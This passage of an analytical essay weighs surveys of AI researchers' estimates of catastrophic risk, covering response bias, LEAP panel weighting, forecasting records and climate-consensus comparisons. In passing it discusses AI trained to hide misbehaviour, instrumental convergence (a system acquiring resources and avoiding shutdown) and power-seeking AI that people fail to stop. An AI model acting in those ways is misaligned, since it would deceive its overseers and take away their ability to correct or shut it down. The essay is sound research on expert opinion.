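The same method works for the 2023 survey, in which authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited. The 2019 figures suggest that perhaps 40% of authors at leading venues have that many citations. If so, this group made up about 28% of respondents. Overall, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The correction would bring the median below 5% only if no more than about 12% of the more cited authors gave an answer that high, compared with 75% of the rest. Opinions within one field are very unlikely to differ that much by citation count.

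These calculations assume that the highly cited people who answered think like those who did not. This assumption matters a good deal because most highly cited people did not answer. In the 2019 example, the members of the top fifth who did not answer make up about 17% of everyone invited. If their average were 20 points higher than everyone else's, and the highly cited people who did answer matched other respondents, the true mean would be about 10.5% instead of 7%. Weighting by h-index couldn't correct this, because it would only give more weight to the highly cited people who answered.

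Highly cited researchers have so little effect on the average that it is a very poor guide to what they think. They could be far more worried than their colleagues, or not worried at all, and the published figure would be almost the same.

### How LEAP recruited its experts

LEAP looks like a better source, because Murphy and colleagues set out to recruit the prominent experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed its members about once a month since June 2025. Between them, 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys:

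| Group | Experts | How the institute found them |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | citation rankings, top-rated conference papers, leading university departments |
| Industry | 76 | contributors to leading AI models, technical staff at well-funded AI companies |
| Economists | 68 | citation rankings, an existing panel of economists, conferences on the economics of AI |
| Policy | 119 | research staff at think tanks and similar bodies |

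The institute also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI, 12 of whom joined. Invitees could recommend others, and the form asked for two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. These recommendations led to 172 further invitations.

To find top computer scientists, Murphy and colleagues used OpenAlex, a database of research papers. They took papers on AI and computer vision published since 2012, dropped those with fewer than 30 citations, and added up each author's citations. They invited the 200 authors with the highest totals. They also invited 100 others who had published their first paper within the past 12 years, ranking them by citations per year so that newer work had a fair chance. The team later extended both lists and added 75 senior authors. It counted a broad range of topics as AI, from reinforcement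 learning to mapping mineral deposits, so an author on the list may not work on anything like today's most capable systems.

Among authors found through OpenAlex with available data, the median had 137,732 citations, compared with 7,100 for the computer scientists who joined LEAP. Ten of those 76 computer scientists were among the 200 most-cited authors, so about one in twenty of those 200 took part as a computer scientist. A few more may be on the panel as industry experts, since the institute classifies members by their current employer. Müller and Bostrom got answers from 29% of their most-cited authors, but they asked for one short questionnaire, while LEAP members commit to a monthly survey that takes the median expert 44 minutes. LEAP members receive $2,000 a year, which is generous for a survey, but a famous researcher may not join for that amount.

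Acceptance was low among other experts too. Murphy and colleagues' extended lists had 4,013 names, and 280 of those people (7%) completed at least one survey. The remaining panel members presumably joined mainly through recommendations. The completion rate was 8% for people listed as computer scientists, 11% for policy researchers and 3% for people in industry. Of the 67 superforecasters invited, 60 took part.

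The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first and second surveys, and by another 4% between the second and third. Still, 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first survey and the eighth, about nine months apart. Murphy and colleagues don't report whether highly cited experts were more likely to leave.

### What the weighting corrects

Unlike the conference surveys' organisers, LEAP's organisers weight their published results. They adjust the experts' answers to match the original invitation list on age, experience, gender, continent, education and employment at a leading AI company. They also give each of the four expert groups a quarter of the total weight, so computer scientists count for only a quarter of any result for "experts".

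The most important adjustment is for ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible and has long funded work on risks from AI. Murphy and colleagues define such ties broadly, including anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or existential risk. By this definition, 14% of people on the original list had such ties, compared with 28% of respondents. If all respondents had come from that list, people with ties would have been 2.4 times as likely to take part as people without them. Later invitations and recommendations may explain some of the difference.

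This is the most direct evidence so far that people who work on AI risk are keener to join surveys about the future of AI. But the group makes up only 14% of the list, so a ratio of 2.4 has a limited effect. If people with these ties put the risk of catastrophe 20 percentage points higher on average than everyone else, the unweighted mean would be about 3 points too high. Murphy and colleagues' results did not change meaningfully when they gave this group less weight, but they were testing the first three surveys, which covered subjects such as electricity use, drug discovery and AI companionship. Opinions about catastrophe probably depend much more on ties to the movement than opinions about those subjects do.

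The weighting does not include citations. Murphy and colleagues say there was no clear difference in prominence between the top-cited computer scientists who took part, who averaged 120,000 citations, and those invited, who averaged 148,000. If only about ten people took part, that comparison is very fragile, since one more participant with 400,000 citations would have raised the participants' average to about 145,000.

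They also report forecasts separately for each of the four expert groups and find that the differences are small and rarely statistically significant. This is some evidence that the panel's computer scientists expect about the same pace of progress as its economists and policy researchers. It can't show whether eminent computer scientists differ from ordinary ones, because the institute recruited hardly any ordinary ones.

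### The panel's forecasts of catastrophe

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, which today would mean more than 800 million deaths. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median probabilities that AI causes such a catastrophe if progress up to 2030 is slow and if it is rapid. The middle column has their forecasts without either assumption.

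| Catastrophe caused by AI | Slow progress | No assumption | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The experts also estimated the probability of a catastrophe this large from any cause. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one.

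The institute's summary does not break down these catastrophe forecasts by type of expert or give the superforecasters' or the public's figures. It does compare all three groups on a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event before the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster put the chance at 70%, the median expert at 62% and the median member of the public at 35%.

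The three groups might not be in the same order for the larger catastrophe. The experts' figures fall from 62% to 2% between the two questions, so we can't infer much about people's views on mass death from their views on serious accidents. A superforecaster might well expect a cyberattack to do $100 billion of damage and think it almost impossible for AI to kill 800 million people.

The panel's estimate of 5% by 2100 matches the conference authors' 2023 median of 5%, but the match could easily be a coincidence, so it doesn't show that prominent experts agree with the wider field. The panel's question has a lower threshold, because it counts a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity even if the rest recover. It is narrower in one way, because it leaves out a future in which people permanently lose control but few of them die. The panel also answered more than two years later, and economists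 and policy researchers account for half the weight in its estimate.

### How large a difference could these surveys have found?

If a survey finds no significant difference between highly cited researchers and others, there may be none, or the survey may have been too small to find it. Suppose about 40% of researchers hold some view, such as that an extremely bad outcome is at least 10% likely. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true gap between two groups of n₁ and n₂ people has to be about:

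2.8 × √(0.24 × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

The 0.24 is 40% times 60%. The table applies this formula to each survey, although nobody has published most of these comparisons. For 2019 and 2023, it assumes that the top fifth of authors made up 13.2% of respondents, as in the earlier calculation.

| Possible comparison | People in each group | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13: most-cited authors and the Greek association | 29 and 26 | 37 points |
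| 2016: top quarter of respondents by citations and the rest | 88 and 264 | 17 points |
| 2019: top fifth of authors by h-index and the rest | 49 and 324 | 21 points |
| 2023: top fifth of authors by citations and the rest | about 360 and 2,340 | 8 points |
| LEAP: computer scientists and other experts | 76 and 263 | 18 points |
| LEAP: computer scientists in the top 200 by citations and the others | 10 and 66 | 47 points |

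These figures slightly understate the uncertainty because they don't account for weighting, dropout or skipped questions. They also measure only chance variation, not whether the highly cited researchers who answered differed from those who didn't.

If half of highly cited researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, compared with 38% of everyone else, most people would consider that 12-point gap important. Of these surveys, only the 2023 survey was large enough to detect it reliably. Its organisers could still check for such a gap by looking up every respondent's citations, if they kept names linked to answers and participants had agreed to that use. On LEAP, if 40% of the less cited computer scientists held this view, almost nine of the ten most cited would have to hold it before the difference was likely to reach statistical significance.

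## Should the most-cited researchers' views count for more?

Suppose 1,000 researchers estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The 100 most-cited average 20% and the other 900 average 10%, so the overall mean is 11%. Counting each of the 100 most-cited ten times raises the mean to 15.3%. If both groups had averaged 11%, the extra weight would not have changed the mean. Nobody has published a comparison showing which case better describes AI researchers.

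An average weighted this way is an attempt to estimate the risk itself, on the theory that some people judge it better than others, rather than a description of what the field believes. By the earlier formula for unequal weights, the weighting also makes the 1,000 answers only about as precise as 330 equally weighted ones. That loss of precision is justified only if the most-cited researchers are better judges of the danger.

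### Reasons to trust them more

Arguments about catastrophe depend on technical claims, such as the claim that training can teach a system to hide its misbehaviour. Someone who has spent decades finding out why training methods fail should assess such claims better than someone who has only read about them. But AI research has many branches, and an authority on computer vision may know little about how language models behave. Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, quotes Roman Yampolskiy's comparison: "a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert".

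Prominent researchers may also hear about results early, especially if they work at a leading company. Some evidence suggests that inside knowledge helps. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and AI experts had expected too little, while company leaders had expected slightly too much. Developments the leaders predicted within six months generally took six to 18 months. However, the most-cited authors are a different group, and many are professors without access to unreleased models. Knowing about results a few months early also helps much more with a forecast for next year than with one for 2100.

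The third argument is that these researchers have been right before. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun worked on neural networks long before most of their colleagues thought the approach promising, which suggests unusually good judgement about where AI was heading. But we picked them out after the approach succeeded. If 1,000 researchers each chose one of ten approaches at random, about 100 would choose the one that later succeeded and become highly cited without any foresight. Luck can't be the whole explanation, since these three also made the approach work. But they disagree about the danger of AI, even though all three judged neural networks well.

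### Reasons to trust them less

Citation counts tend to be higher for work that many other people could use and for researchers at well-known institutions. Carbon Brief ranked the 500 most-cited climate authors and found that almost half were at US institutions, 4% came from the global south and 10% were women. Rankings may also reinforce themselves. Climate researchers from the global south objected in Quartz that another such list enhances the position and reputation of the people on it. A similar imbalance in AI could shift the estimate of risk, since conference authors who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates than the rest. An analyst could reduce the problem by ranking people within regions or by counting only recent citations.

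A more serious objection is that building AI systems and forecasting their effects on society are different skills. One way to see how much this matters is to split the risk into parts:

risk = P(very capable AI) × P(it seeks power, if built) × P(people fail to stop it, if it does)

With made-up values of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3, the risk is 4.8%. If a brilliant engineer persuades us that the first number should be 0.9, the risk rises only to 5.4%. The last number depends on governments, companies and military planners, and reasonable people could put it anywhere from 0.05 to 0.6, which gives a risk between 0.8% and 9.6%. Research success is good evidence of judgement about the first number, some evidence about the second and hardly any about the third, so highly cited researchers' answers about the third shouldn't get extra weight.

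The best reply is that nobody else has proved good at forecasting the social effects either. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *'We are driving in the fog'* that more than 200 economists and 16 Nobel laureates have called for urgent work to understand what AI will do to the economy. If economists of that standing think they have little basis for predicting its effects on jobs and productivity, an analyst can't simply rely on them for the third number. But this is a reason to be less confident in everyone's estimates, and it doesn't make the engineers' estimates any better.

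Eminent researchers may also have more to gain or lose. Some own shares in AI companies or run them, and the Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) mentions the cynical view that companies talk up the danger to make their products look powerful before selling shares to the public. Others have built a reputation on AI and may not want to believe that it is dangerous, or have warned about it so publicly that backing down would be embarrassing. These incentives can bias estimates in either direction, so we can't infer from someone's stake whether their estimate is too high or too low. Junior researchers have stakes too, since they need jobs and may fear ridicule. Leaving Google removed one obvious conflict of interest for Hinton, who remained worried afterwards.

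### Do people who know the arguments worry more?

If citations are a poor measure of expertise on catastrophe, an analyst might give more weight to people who know the arguments about it. To test how common that knowledge is, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and received 111 responses (about 10%). Respondents needed only graduate coursework in machine learning, a published paper or a year of relevant work, so they did not have to be eminent. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

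One of the concepts was instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The share who knew it well or fairly well was 21%, which the paper's abstract reports as the share who had "heard of" it. Another 16% or so knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

| Concept | Know it well or fairly well | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
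|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than people) | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (aiming AI at what people would want if wiser) | 8% | 77% |

People can understand the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term. About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that advanced AI systems would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what the idea predicts.

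People who knew the term "scalable oversight" better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Because the sample is so small, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to just below zero. The gap was larger on whether people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. Only 15% of those who knew the term well (about four people) agreed, compared with 41% of the rest.

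Safety researchers could account for most of the correlation. There were at most about ten of them, and Field recruited most of them through an AI safety fellowship. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for industry staff. If they also scored two points higher on familiarity than everyone else, which is plausible for people who work on the subject, they would produce a correlation of nearly −0.2 even if familiarity and agreement were unrelated among the other respondents. Recalculating the correlation without them would be a simple check.

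Even a strong correlation would have more than one explanation. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, in which case learning the arguments makes people more worried. But people who are already worried also have more reason to read about AI safety and learn its vocabulary than people who think the danger is silly. In the survey of philosophers described earlier, specialists in the philosophy of religion were far more likely than their colleagues to believe in God. They know the arguments best, but many presumably chose the speciality because they already believed.

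Self-selection into the survey also makes the link between familiarity and concern harder to interpret, as Field acknowledges. If researchers who know the arguments well and reject them decline such surveys, as Thomas Dietterich did in 2023, the results overstate the link. They understate it if the nonrespondents are instead people who neither know nor care about the subject.

Field's survey included a small experiment on learning. Each respondent read one randomly assigned passage, either one of three warnings about technology or a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk, and rated the same statements before and after. Concern rose slightly, but the change could easily have been chance. This is evidence against the idea that a few pages of argument will convert a sceptic, but it is little evidence about the effect of months of study. Only 87 people got past the reading,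 about 22 per passage, so the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about one point on the five-point scale between the readers of any two passages.

The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts. Giving more weight to technical knowledge would therefore lower the sample's measured concern, while giving more weight to knowledge of the risk arguments would raise it.

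### Climate scientists ranked by citations

The best-known attempt to rank experts on a disputed question comes from climate science. *Expert Credibility in Climate Change* (Anderegg, Prall and colleagues, 2010) divided 1,372 researchers into two groups. The convinced group had helped write the main scientific report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) or signed statements supporting its conclusion that people had caused much of the recent warming. The unconvinced group had signed statements expressing doubt. The paper compared the two groups' publications and citations, and found that about 97% of the leading researchers were convinced, including all but one of the top 50. Anderegg defended these measures on the grounds that universities use them in hiring and tenure decisions (*Scientific expertise lacking among 'doubters' of climate change, says Stanford-led analysis*,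 2010).

Critics objected that Anderegg and colleagues had assumed IPCC authors were convinced. The team replied that 117 of the 619 contributors had signed a supporting statement and only one a sceptical one, and that the results were similar without those who had signed nothing. Other critics pointed out that the study could not count scientists who had never taken a public position. The team accepted this but cited two direct surveys of scientists that had found similar levels of agreement.

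A third objection was that journals might reject sceptics' work, so their low citation counts would reflect exclusion rather than a lack of expertise. Anderegg and colleagues answered that Google Scholar, their source, also covers journals open to sceptical papers. They also looked at qualifications, which don't depend on journal editors. In a sample of the unconvinced group, 30% had either no documented doctorate or one outside the natural sciences, compared with an estimated 5% of climate researchers in one of the direct surveys.

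Ranking experts by citations can easily become circular. A later study, *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, compares 224 published contrarians with the 224 most-cited climate scientists on its list, and finds that the scientists had published 3.8 times as many papers. Since the study chose the scientists for their citations, a large gap was almost guaranteed. The same would happen if someone compared the publication records of AI sceptics with those of the most-cited people who are worried about AI, or the records of worried people with those of the most-cited sceptics.

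The climate method doesn't transfer easily to AI because it ranked people by their work on the subject in dispute. Anderegg and colleagues compare this approach to choosing a cancer treatment, where an oncologist's opinion matters much more than a cardiologist's. The later study's *Addendum* notes that even an accomplished meteorologist's papers would not count unless they were about climate change. Most highly cited AI papers are about making systems work, so applying the method strictly would mean ignoring those citations and ranking people by their papers on catastrophic risk. That would favour safety researchers, most of whom were probably worried before they published anything.

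Some of Anderegg's critics similarly wanted to count only scientists who study how much of the warming people have caused. Anderegg's team replied that this would leave almost nobody in the unconvinced group. Researchers can check climate specialists' conclusions against physics and a long temperature record. No comparable record exists for AI catastrophes, so agreement among AI safety specialists is weaker evidence that they are right.

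### Asking a panel of eminent economists

The Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school uses eminent opinion in another way, by polling standing panels of economists. In September 2026, it asked its finance panel whether the economy depends too much on AI. The column introducing the poll opened with the chance of human extinction, but the questions were about investment, where the panel's expertise is not in doubt.

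The Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* prints six of the answers with names and reasons. Steve Kaplan and Loretta Mester agreed that AI investment puts the wider economy at risk. Kaplan thought the likely benefits made the gamble "extremely favorable", while Mester pointed to growing debt and to suppliers who fund their customers. Darrell Duffie thought this kind of funding makes the system more fragile. Jonathan Parker thought it keeps losses away from banks and pension funds.

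Readers learn more from these reasons than from a count of who agreed, and they can discount an argument that seems weak, whoever made it. Publishing names also lets readers look for conflicts of interest. A similar panel of highly cited AI researchers would make good use of their technical knowledge, although people may be more cautious when they have to sign their answers than in an anonymous survey. Readers would still have to decide what to do when eminent people disagree, as these six did.

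### What forecasting records add

Forecasts whose outcomes are known test judgement more directly than citations do. The largest set that also covers existential risk comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons answered 172 questions, 38 of which now have known outcomes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups badly underestimated AI progress.

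| AI result that occurred | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

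The specialists' forecasts on AI were better than the superforecasters', but perhaps only because the specialists expected more from technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The specialists' forecast for removing carbon dioxide from the air was 60 times too high, and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

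Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between the groups did. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Relying on a few eminent people would lose some of that benefit, because individual errors are less likely to cancel out in a small group.

Later forecasts were too cautious as well. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and that the total had already reached $100 billion in July. Todd also quotes AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, in which the median researcher expected AI to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was among the few who had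 predicted anything like it, but one correct prediction is very weak evidence about prominent people's judgement in general.

Most forecasters have so far been right that AI would not have large effects on employment or GDP by now. *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) describes a spring 2026 survey of economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the general public. About 80% of each group expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like 2026. Giving one group more weight makes no difference when all four agree so closely. Someone can also predict AI's effects correctly while misjudging its capabilities.

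### Why short-run accuracy is weak evidence about catastrophe

In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and estimates of various long-run risks. If the more accurate forecasters had given consistently higher or lower estimates, that would have been a reason to trust their side. Skill may still be related to the estimates, because luck affects so many of the results that 38 questions measure skill poorly. If skill explained only a quarter of the variation in accuracy scores, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and long-run estimates would show up as about 0.2.

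More resolved questions would reduce the role of luck, but most would still concern things that are easier to predict than catastrophe. A benchmark score depends mainly on how fast AI improves. A good record of predicting such scores is little help in predicting whether a capable system would turn against people, or whether anyone could stop it.

Waiting also does little to show who is right. If one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.1%, ten years without a catastrophe would favour the second by only 0.999¹⁰ / 0.99¹⁰, or about 1.09 to 1. Extinction would be evidence for the first forecaster, but nobody would be left to record it.

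The errors about AI progress do matter for estimates of risk, because LEAP's experts put the risk much higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow. Anyone who agrees and made an estimate while expecting slow progress should now raise it, whether they are a superforecaster or a highly cited professor. How far depends on how much more dangerous they think rapid progress is, and no forecasting record has yet tested that judgement.
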